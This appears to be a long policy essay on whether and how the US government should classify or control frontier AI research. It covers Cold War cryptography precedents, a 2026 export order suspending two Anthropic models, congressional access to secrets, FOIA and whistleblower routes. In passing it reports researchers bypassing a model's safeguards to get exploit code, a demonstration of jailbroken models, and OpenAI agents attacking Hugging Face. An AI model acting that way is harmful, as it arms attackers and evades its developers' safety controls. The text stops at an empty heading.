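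The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981, a panel convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and the author could refuse. Davida, whose cipher device the patent office had tried to keep secret three years earlier, was the panel's only dissenter. Some researchers submitted papers, but many didn't, and the agency seldom asked for changes. Researchers kept publishing, and the resulting ciphers now protect online shopping.

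The arrangement resembles the review of new models under Executive Order 14409, which is also voluntary and involves the NSA before release. A tenured professor could ignore the NSA with few consequences, but a developer that wants Pentagon contracts, export licences and permission to release its next model to customers is in a weaker position. A voluntary review may therefore achieve more now than it did then.

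### The 1985 policy on open research

President Reagan settled the argument over restricting university science in September 1985 by issuing National Security Decision Directive 189. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should use classification if national security requires control. A National Academy of Sciences panel had found in 1982 that open university research accounted for little of the technology the Soviet Union was getting from the West. Later administrations have reaffirmed the directive.

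Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research, NSDD-189, offers AI companies less protection than they might hope. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and excludes proprietary research. The definition covers a university team's paper on training methods but not an unpublished method at OpenAI or Anthropic, and frontier developers now publish much less than they did a few years ago.

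The directive at least gave researchers a clear choice between classified and open work, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used a measure that fell between the two.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Export law lets the government control private technology without making it secret. For example, the Commerce Department can send a single company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for certain transactions, without first going through public rule-making. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China.

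Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one.

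At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered it to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says he gave no reason. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* says Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.

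Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone. The export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons, so green card holders could still lawfully have used the models if Anthropic had been able to identify them, even though they can't hold an ordinary clearance.

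The government and Anthropic gave very different accounts of what had gone wrong. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. Sacks described the bypass as making a cyberweapon operable, while Anthropic said the flaw was narrow. In Anthropic's later tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. These are the company's own results, but they are at least specific, and the officials offered no comparable public evidence.

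Anthropic then trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement altogether (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

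Officials gained more than a filter from the export controls. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, technical staff to work beside government testers, and a significant amount of computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. Still, agencies that wanted to know more about a developer's next model got more from 18 days of export controls than the published text of NSPM-11 called for from any company.

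### Was using the model an export?

The order's legal basis was weak in places. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export control law.

The main question is whether a foreigner who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export. A deemed export occurs only if the company releases technology or source code to the foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this probably doesn't happen, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The rules also exclude compiled software from deemed exports,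 although a determined engineer can reverse-engineer it into something like the source code. Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers, but distillation is also a laborious form of reverse engineering, like recovering source code from compiled software.

Rozenshtein's view is somewhat more favorable to the government. He thinks the weights clearly count as technology, so Commerce could control which of Anthropic's staff may handle them. Some of a model's answers might count too, if they contain information needed to develop controlled hacking tools. He also doubts that remote use in general is an export, and notes that in January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to it.

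A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which left the court little reason to decide the question.

Lutnick had not classified anything, so Anthropic was free to describe the order publicly, and did so the day it arrived. Bloomberg published the letter itself on 16 June, which allowed lawyers and customers to attack it. If the order had been classified, Anthropic might have had to turn off a product used by hundreds of millions of people without saying why.

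The order also did not restrict the research itself. Anthropic's American staff could have published a full account of how they trained Fable, and export rules generally exempt published information. A developer could therefore escape some controls by publishing its methods, which is the opposite of what officials would want.

### What Congress would have to write

Congress could pass an AI version of the Atomic Energy Act. Such a law was easier to write in 1946, because the government had built the plants, employed the scientists and owned the bomb material. In AI, private companies have most of the equivalent facilities, staff and materials.

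The law would also have to define which research is secret, since "AI research" includes undergraduate mathematics and code that runs on phones. Congress could limit the rule to methods developed for the largest training runs, such as those above 10²⁶ computing operations, the general threshold President Biden set in 2023 for compulsory reporting. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing power, so a method covered one year might be used well below the threshold the next.

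Courts would then have to consider the First Amendment, which puts a heavy burden on the government to justify stopping publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. In 1984 it held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government might owe compensation to companies whose methods it took out of commercial use. The leading developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so that compensation could be very large.

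Rozenshtein wants Congress to write a licensing framework for frontier models, with proper standards and a defined procedure. Such a framework would be much easier to draft than a secrecy law because a licence applies to an identifiable product.

### The case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, a set of essays published in June 2024. In one of them, "Lock Down the Labs," he argued that American companies were in effect handing their most important discoveries to China. He wanted to protect both model weights and what he called algorithmic secrets, the methods that make training work better. He wrote that weights would matter most once models became truly powerful, but that researchers were already inventing the methods that would produce those models.

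He estimated that better algorithms make training roughly three times as efficient each year, so a three-year lead would be equivalent to having about 30 times as much computing power. He thought American controls on chip exports perhaps triple Chinese laboratories' computing costs. If these figures are even roughly right, it makes little sense to spend so much effort on controlling chips while leaving the algorithms unprotected.

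Aschenbrenner proposed that data centres have no outside connections and be as well guarded as the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in secure rooms, undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and have less freedom to leave their jobs. He thought only the government had the expertise and the legal power to do this, including the power to threaten leakers with prison.

In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He didn't necessarily expect nationalisation. Companies might work under contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with the government, with a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure location. He worried about theft, but also that chief executives would control something as powerful as a nuclear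 arsenal and that commercial competition would push companies to skip safety work. He presented the project mainly as a forecast and admitted that it might go badly.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's expectation of human-level AI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The timeline now looks more plausible, but his political forecast has only partly come true. By December 2026 the government had security partnerships with willing companies and a new task force reporting to the president. But the leading developers were still private rivals selling to the public, and no joint project had begun.

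In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across almost all mental work. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give AI supplies top priority in defence purchasing. The commissioners were concerned that China would develop such AI first. The recommendation did not mention classifying research, although the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggested it. Congress hasn't set up the programme.

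In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the consultancy Gladstone AI stated that Chinese spies had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory, but conceded that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) starts from a scenario in which the US government has taken direct control of AGI development, and sets out four priorities and seven safety features to reduce the risks.

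The ideas that gained ground in 2026 mostly concerned who can use a model. They included the House's remote-access bill and a June proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to let the government block a model if outside assessment finds its risks unacceptable, with protections against political favouritism. Neither proposal would make the research itself secret.

### What did officials tell Andreessen?

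Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests heavily in AI start-ups, has said that the Biden administration considered classifying AI research. In a December 2024 podcast interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, he said officials had told him in meetings that spring that the government would control AI through a few large companies and that there was no point in funding start-ups. He said that when he objected that nobody could restrict mathematics taught in universities everywhere, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI.

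People who worked in the Biden administration have disputed Andreessen's account. No notes or recording of the meetings are public, and he didn't identify the officials. He also had a financial interest in the outcome and had supported Trump in the election the month before. He may still be reporting a real remark. If an official brought up nuclear physics to explain how far governments have gone in the past, a worried investor could easily have heard it as a plan.

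The Biden administration's public actions don't fit the plan Andreessen describes. In July 2024, a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting open-weight models, which start-ups depend on, though it wanted the government to keep watching for risks. In a national security memorandum that October, Biden asked companies for voluntary tests. The closest match to Andreessen's account came in January 2025, when the administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. That rule exempted open-weight models and did not make any mathematics secret. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

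Andreessen had also imagined in March 2024 what treating AI like the atomic bomb would require. He suggested that China could bribe cleaning staff to plug devices into laptops, and assumed that it already received nightly copies of American AI research. Andreessen was arguing against restrictions on open AI, but Aschenbrenner quoted the passage to argue for locking down the laboratories.

### Would secrecy protect the American lead?

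AI companies face a real risk of theft. Aschenbrenner cites a Google engineer whom prosecutors accused of stealing AI code by pasting it into a notes app and saving the notes as PDFs. In 2023 a hacker read OpenAI employees' internal discussions, and in 2026 OpenAI found a recorder in its conference room.

But good security doesn't require classification. Aschenbrenner himself points out that trading firms protect ideas a competitor could grasp in an hour's conversation, and they do so without security clearances. Companies can limit who sees a method, log what people copy and lock their meeting rooms. Stealing trade secrets for a foreign government is already a serious federal crime. Classification would add government vetting and punish leaks with no foreign connection. That might help against the most determined spies, but it would do little about the ordinary carelessness he describes.

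The Manhattan Project is a less encouraging model for keeping research secret than its admirers suggest, because Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed its designs to Moscow from inside Los Alamos. The Soviet Union's first bomb, in 1949, was close to a copy of the American one. Aschenbrenner prefers the example of Enrico Fermi, who held back a 1940 measurement showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German physicists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their project. Some historians think German officials knew that very pure graphite might work but judged it too expensive. Fermi kept quiet because his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him to, not because the government had classified his result.

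Much of the knowledge is already public and can't be made secret again. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Aschenbrenner acknowledges that companies published nearly everything until a couple of years before he wrote. Chinese companies now make their own advances and release strong models that anyone can download. American secrecy could therefore protect only future discoveries by American companies, and only until someone else made them too.

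Classifying research would not prevent distillation either, which is the best-documented form of copying. A company could put every researcher in a secure room, and others could still copy its models' abilities through its public service. To stop that entirely, the company would have to stop selling its best models. Aschenbrenner expected private companies to develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed, but investors who have put billions into a company might not want to wait.

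Under a secrecy regime, the United States would lose some of the people who create its lead. Present clearance rules would force most foreign researchers to leave any project that became classified. Some of them would find work in other countries and take what they know with them. Rozenshtein notes that even a control on weights alone could shut out some of the people needed to fix the problems that worry the government.

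Secrecy would also slow safety work. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that security strong enough to stop the best-equipped states would greatly slow both safety research and research on making models more capable. Staff would work under severe restrictions. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says a secret national project would probably need more protection than most SCIFs, which already ban phones and even fitness trackers.

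If frontier AI research were classified, outsiders would find fewer mistakes. Researchers at Amazon, not Anthropic or the government, found the weakness in Fable 5 within days of the model's release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that independent testers will need more access as models become more sophisticated. Under classification, each tester would need a clearance and a sponsor, and legislators and the public would usually have no way to learn what the testers found.

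Aschenbrenner answers the general problem of delay by arguing that a laboratory working at 90 per cent of its speed with its secrets intact is better for the country than one working at full speed with all its discoveries stolen. That would be convincing if those were the only two possibilities, but in practice security reduces theft without ending it, and the sort of secrecy he wants could slow research by much more than a tenth.

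Other countries would react too. RUSI thinks the June cut-off strengthened the case in Europe for home-grown AI, and notes that a group of British companies had just announced a "sovereign" frontier model. It also expects poorer countries to rely more on open Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, which Singapore's national programme already builds on. Access was restricted for only 18 days, and a permanent secret programme would probably alienate allies more.

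Making the research secret might lead rivals to respond more dangerously. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner presents AI as a contest for national survival, much as great powers have presented earlier threats, and that this framing has led them to put their own security ahead of shared dangers. It also faults him for dismissing a pause in development and for being too pessimistic about international cooperation. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a related objection in March 2025, arguing that a country that saw the United States racing in secret towards a decisive weapon might sabotage the project before it could succeed. Secrecy would make this worse in one respect, because Beijing couldn't tell how close the Americans were and might assume the worst.

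Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest for model weights, which a thief can use immediately and almost nobody outside a company needs to see. The government could set strict security standards for weights, help companies meet them, and vet the few people who can copy a whole model. It could do this without classifying any research, and could change the standards later if they proved wrong.

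## What can Congress, courts and the public still check?

Officials can keep much of what they know about frontier models from the public without a secrecy law for AI research. They already classify some of it and decline to publish the rest. Members of Congress can see more of this information than anyone else outside the executive branch. Judges, journalists and company employees have more limited ways to get it.

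### What members of Congress may see

Senators and representatives do not need a security clearance. Election gives them access to classified information, just as office gives it to the President and federal judges, but the CIA director must hold a clearance, according to ClearanceJobs' *the 411 on congressional security clearances* (2023). Committee assignments, which party leaders control, largely determine what a member sees. House members must swear an oath of secrecy once in each two-year Congress, but senators do not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026).

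Members of Congress still need a reason to see a particular secret, and the legislative and executive branches disagree about who judges that reason. According to *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, from the watchdog group POGO, congressional rules leave the decision to the relevant congressional office, but the executive branch holds that it belongs to the agency where the information originated. The agency has the documents, so it has the advantage unless Congress is willing to issue a subpoena or withhold money.

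The executive can also limit which members of Congress it informs. It normally reports intelligence activities to the two intelligence committees, but it may tell only the "Gang of Eight" about the most sensitive covert operations. These are the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the two most senior members of each intelligence committee. For some special access programs, the Defense Secretary may likewise report only to the chair and senior minority member of each of the four defence committees. If the Pentagon put an AI project into such a program, as few as eight members of Congress might know about it.

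### Few cleared staff, many committees

A senator who hears in a secret briefing that a model completed 24 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack needs someone to tell her whether that is alarming. Her staff often can't, because they aren't allowed to see the evidence.

Each representative may have two cleared staff members in their personal office, and neither may see intelligence compartments. Each senator may also have two, or three if they serve on certain committees, including Armed Services and Homeland Security. The Commerce Committee is not one of them, although it oversees the department that contains the government's civilian AI testers, as Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) notes. Committees can clear their own staff, but the chair decides which positions need clearance.

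POGO reports that 637 Senate staff had active clearances in April 2019 and that 284 of them could see compartmented intelligence. Only 37 of the 100 senators had staff with that access, which matters because the best intelligence on foreign AI laboratories is probably compartmented. These figures are old, and POGO found no public count for the House. To see nuclear secrets, staff need separate access from the Energy Department and a written justification, such as committee work or a nuclear facility in the member's district.

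Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Congressional staff can't get interim clearances, so an AI adviser a new member hires that month may still be waiting for a clearance in the summer.

Oversight is also split among committees. The NSA answers mainly to the intelligence and armed services committees, the nuclear testers to armed services and energy, and CISA to homeland security. Under its rules, the House Armed Services Committee is supposed to open its classified files to any House member with a need to know. On the House intelligence committee, the chair decides whether to grant access after consulting the senior minority member, and may refuse, offer only a briefing, or forbid notes. A member of another committee who wanted to compare the NSA's results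 with CAISI's would need a colleague's permission.

Holding office does not give state legislators access to classified information. The Californians who wrote their state's 2025 law on frontier models had no right to see federal test results. In Britain, a committee of nine MPs and peers oversees the intelligence agencies and sees secret material, but the prime minister can remove sensitive passages from its reports, and other MPs have no general right to see those passages. No foreign parliament has a right to American test results, even for models its own citizens use.

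### What may a member repeat?

The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971, when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record. But a member who repeats a secret in public can still face an ethics committee inquiry and punishment by their chamber, and agencies may stop sharing secrets with them.

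Members of Congress tend to hint at classified information rather than disclose it. In May 2011, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, who both sat on the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. Listeners could tell that the interpretation was surprising, but not what it was. Two years later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had been collecting the phone records of millions of Americans.

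Some politicians choose not to see classified information. Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, refused the clearance he needed to read a secret report on foreign interference, arguing that it would stop him from speaking freely. His critics replied that he was choosing ignorance. Both sides have a point, since a politician who has been briefed has to worry that repeating a newspaper story will confirm it, but one who hasn't may get the facts wrong.

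Members of Congress can try to get around this by asking for an answer in two parts. In August 2026, five Democratic senators asked officials for "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. One of them, Mark Warner, is the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee and so belongs to the Gang of Eight. He may not have been able to get the answer through his access, or he may have wanted one he could quote.

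### Closed is not the same as classified

A host can close a meeting simply by keeping the public out. Unlike people who hear classified information, those who attend are usually free to describe it afterwards, unless they have promised not to.

The best-known recent example was a closed briefing at the Capitol on 16 September 2026, where Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prize-winning pioneer of neural networks, spoke to senators and representatives at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the other planned speakers as the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face. SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a Korean report, says that Sanders invited both parties but that John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican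 who came. HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) notes that nobody kept minutes or testified under oath, because it was a briefing and not a hearing.

Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). His reasons were that researchers who once expected superintelligence in 30 to 50 years now often expect it in a few, and that AI has begun to design better AI. He cited no secret evidence, and anyone can look into both claims. The shorter forecasts show that researchers have changed their minds, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. The one-year figure was his judgement of how long lawmakers have, and he didn't say that superintelligence would arrive by then.

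The classified sessions on record gave the public less information. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). An aide said the sessions covered the security of critical infrastructure and Chinese copying of American models. The public doesn't know whether staff heard anything the companies had not already announced. Around the same time, members watched a demonstration of models with their safeguards bypassed, which Representative August Pfluger afterwards called "very scary". The report doesn't describe that demonstration as classified. His reaction shows that jailbroken models can give frightening answers, which was already well known, but not how fast models are improving.

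On 14 September the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, asked for a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, technology reaching China and AI-enabled cyberattacks. His statement gave no date for the briefing, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), and no public account shows that it has taken place. Part of the briefing may not have needed to be classified, since a White House official had treated the testing framework as unclassified in August.

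Closed meetings have their own drawbacks. In 2023 Schumer held nine private "AI Insight Forums" for senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that technology executives got extraordinary access and that the Senate released no comprehensive record. They also partly blame the secrecy for the later failure of AI bills, which is harder to show because many bills fail after public hearings too.

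### Freedom of information requests

The Freedom of Information Act, under which Protect Democracy sued over the August framework, covers the executive branch but not Congress or private companies. An agency may withhold information that officials have properly classified. A judge can read the disputed records in private, but judges usually give great weight to officials' sworn statements about the harm that release would cause. Other statutes add exemptions, such as a 1959 law that lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its own activities.

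The exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information matters just as much for AI, because it covers unclassified material. In 2019, in a case about grocery stores' food-stamp sales, the Supreme Court ruled that business information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Much of what a developer tells CAISI would probably meet that test, so a journalist who requested an unclassified evaluation of a new model could receive heavily redacted pages.

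An agency can refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if the answer itself would be secret. The NSA might reply this way to someone who asked whether it had tested a particular model.

Records requests can reveal information even when officials withhold the records. Protect Democracy got no records from its narrower search, but the list of withheld records showed that officials had sent messages to AI labs about trusted partners.

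### Courts and secret evidence

Federal judges don't need a clearance to see classified evidence, but lawyers opposing the government do. In a criminal trial, prosecutors who want to protect a secret may have to give the defendant a summary that serves the defense nearly as well, or risk having the charge dismissed. Someone who sues the government has less protection. The head of a department can claim the state secrets privilege, and if the judge accepts the claim, the evidence is excluded. The judge dismisses the case if it can't continue without that evidence.

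The Supreme Court set out the modern rule on state secrets in 1953. Three widows had sued over the crash of a military plane that was testing secret equipment, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. The justices upheld the refusal without reading the report. The families obtained it about half a century later, and it described poor maintenance but contained little or nothing about the secret equipment.

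A hospital that lost early access to a model because of a secret NSA finding would have to persuade a judge that the finding was wrong without seeing it. Under the procurement law at issue in Anthropic's Washington case, officials may show classified material to the judges alone. In California, by contrast, Judge Lin could explain her ruling in detail because the case depended largely on memos, emails and public statements.

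### What a cleared whistleblower can do

An employee who gives classified evidence to a newspaper risks prison, even if the evidence shows wrongdoing. Under a 1998 law, staff and contractors of intelligence agencies can instead take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. Employees may also go to the committees directly, but they must first notify the agency and follow its instructions for doing so securely.

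This route can fail partway. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. Congress learned of the complaint because the inspector general told the committees it existed.

The route also suits AI companies poorly, because an urgent concern has to involve an intelligence activity. If the NSA hid one of its own test results, a cleared engineer could plausibly use the route. If her employer ignored a classified warning about a commercial model, the law might not cover her complaint. A California law in force since January 2026 protects safety staff at frontier developers from retaliation when they report catastrophic dangers to state or federal authorities. But it doesn't entitle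 them to reveal federal secrets, so they can tell fewer people as officials classify more of a problem.

### What can a listener infer from secret evidence?

If an official says that classified evidence shows AI advancing much faster than the public realises, it helps to ask what that evidence could be. The NSA's benchmark measures hacking and the Energy Department's tests measure nuclear knowledge, so a high score on either would not show that AI is improving at everything. Evidence of general progress inside American companies is mostly a trade secret rather than classified, and an official who relied on it might only be repeating what a company had said. Intelligence about foreign laboratories is the most likely source of classified evidence about the pace of AI progress, and the hardest for outsiders to check.

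The listener should then consider whether the official would say the same thing if it were false. A listener might start out thinking it equally likely that AI is or isn't advancing unusually fast. If officials would claim unusually fast progress 90 per cent of the time when it is happening, and 60 per cent of the time when it isn't, perhaps because their agency wants more money, the claim should raise the listener's estimate only from 50 to 60 per cent. If they would make the claim only 10 per cent of the time when it is false, the estimate should rise to 90 per cent. These numbers are invented for illustration. The same reasoning applies to claims that progress is slow, which might suit an official who opposes regulation.

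Secret evidence can also be weaker than the public version of it. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies gave Congress a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons that included serious dissents, notably over whether some aluminium tubes were for nuclear work. The unclassified paper released that month left out most of these doubts, which made it more alarming than the classified estimate. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the classified summary.

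When an executive cites an unreleased model, the evidence normally belongs to the company, which could publish some of it or let outsiders test the model. The company may have a good commercial reason to refuse, but it can't blame classification rules. Developers tend to release models within months, so the public can then compare the executive's predictions with the model itself. It may never be possible to check a claim about a secret Chinese project this way.

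The public can conclude very little from secrecy alone. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, pointed out that if companies were building harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know", because the public can see neither the framework nor the government's evaluations. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, an opinion column, interpreted the same secrecy as a sign that officials had little to hide yet, since nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. It also suggested that a head start on offensive cyber capabilities might be worth keeping private.

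### The 1996 encryption study

A panel of experts once examined whether the public could debate a policy without the classified evidence behind it. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes how, in the early 1990s, American businesses wanted strong encryption while the Clinton administration wanted to preserve police ability to monitor communications. The government limited exports of strong encryption and promoted a system that would make a spare key available to investigators. Much of its reasoning was classified.

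Bobby Inman, the former NSA director who had persuaded some cryptographers to submit their papers to the agency, had already defended this kind of secrecy in 1982. He wrote that public review of the classified information behind such decisions was not "feasible or workable", and argued that the details of why something needs protection are often more sensitive than the thing itself.

In November 1993 Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study cryptography policy, and directed the NSA to cooperate fully. The 16-member panel included a former attorney general; Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the NSA; and Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography. *Confronting a Crisis*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, called the members "ultra-respectable". Thirteen of them obtained clearances and heard classified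 briefings. The last clearance came through about five months after the panel first met, and the panel finished 13 months later.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) addressed a common defence of secret policies, "if you knew what we knew, you would agree with us". The panel's members tried to ask the questions that suspicious outsiders would have asked. All 13 members with security clearances concluded that people could reasonably debate national encryption policy without the classified material.

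Panel members based their reasoning on a distinction between policy and operations. They had heard, for example, about the intelligence activities of particular countries. An official needs a country's name to decide how to treat it tomorrow, but deciding whether Americans should have strong encryption requires knowing only that some countries will be friendly and others hostile. The panel wrote no classified annex and withheld no recommendation because of secrecy. It recommended making policy through open public discussion, with Congress as the best forum, and gradually relaxing the export controls.

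The panel admitted that it couldn't tell whether an agency had withheld something or had nothing to withhold. It trusted what it heard because several members had worked with the agencies on classified matters and noticed no contradictions, and because the agencies had every motive to make their best case. That motive is a strong reason for trust when an agency wants to show that its secrets justify its policy, but a much weaker one when the secrets would embarrass the agency. The three members without clearances also had to take their colleagues' word.

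In 2000 the government greatly relaxed the export controls on encryption, as the panel had recommended. In 2013 the New York Times reported, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA had covertly weakened commercial encryption after losing the public argument in the 1990s. The public could settle the policy without access to classified information, but it couldn't check whether the NSA was respecting the result.

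For AI, the panel's distinction works well on questions of principle. People who haven't seen the NSA's scores can still debate whether developers should need a licence, whether officials should choose a model's first customers, and whether companies may appeal. CBS News quotes Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, who wants to know how the government interprets the law, which people can also discuss without a clearance. Whether to delay a particular model next week is closer to the panel's operational questions, and the secret evidence may well decide it.

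The distinction works less well for the pace of AI progress. In 1996 everyone could see roughly how encryption was developing, and the secrets mostly concerned particular countries and operations. If a developer or an intelligence agency now has strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do most research by itself, that evidence bears on nearly every policy choice. The public would need to know the conclusion and have some way to judge it, but wouldn't need the model's name or the source of the intelligence.

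### When do classified briefings help?

Officials can fairly argue that, without classified briefings, legislators would know only what agencies can say in public. In these briefings, an NSA official can name the software flaw a model found, and a company can admit to a break-in without telling other hackers how it happened. A legislator briefed this way is better informed than one who relies on newspapers, even if she can't tell voters why she changed her mind.

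This argument holds when members can act on what they hear. In December 2004 several Democratic senators, including Wyden, objected to an expensive classified programme that press reports identified as a stealth spy satellite. They couldn't name it, but they could oppose its funding, and in 2007 reporters learned that the Director of National Intelligence had cancelled it. Members of the intelligence committees had the right to see the programme, staff to examine it and a vote on its budget.

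Briefings are a weaker check when they come only from people with an interest in the answer. In April, House staff could at least compare OpenAI's account with Anthropic's because the companies briefed them separately. They could have learned more by also hearing from government testers who had examined the models. Briefings also do little good if few members read the documents, as with the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq, or if the only member present has no cleared adviser.

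Briefings can also replace questions that members could have asked in public. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two more Democratic senators wrote to officials in October about the industry's influence on the unpublished framework. A secret briefing could have answered their questions, but it might also have left them unable to discuss the answers. Congress can avoid that by holding one private and one public hearing, as lawmakers did in December 2026 when they questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over concerns that China might have gained access to more powerful chips.

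## Do classified channels make governments less dependent on company accounts?

Legislators in a secret briefing depend on what officials know, which the officials may have learned from a developer. To check for themselves what a finished model can do, officials mostly need a copy of it and people who can test it. But the evidence about how a company trained the model, and what it will build next, stays inside the company.

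The table breaks governments' dependence on companies for information into five questions. The entries follow from how each channel works, so a secret arrangement with a particular developer could go further than the table shows.

| Question | What cleared staff add | What classified tests add | What threat intelligence adds | What classified use adds | What only the company has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
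| What can a released model do? | Help in reading odd results | Scores on secret nuclear or hacking tasks | How real attackers use it | How well it does an agency's own work | Records of what its public users ask |
| What can an unreleased model do? | Whatever they choose to disclose | Scores, if the company submits it | Mostly news of foreign models | Nothing until the agency installs it | Which models exist and what they do inside the company |
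| How did the company train it? | Explanations in a secret briefing | Very little | Signs of copying or theft | The model's size and structure, if the contract allows | Data, methods and failed training runs |
| How fast will progress continue? | Informed opinions | A series of scores over time | Some foreign developers' plans | Scores over time on the same work | Research plans and early results |
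| Who has the skill to judge? | A few experts to consult | Practice for the testers | Analysts who know the attackers | Experience of a model's failures | The engineers who know the model best |

Britain has published the best evidence that a government can answer the first two questions for itself.

### Breaking into simulated networks

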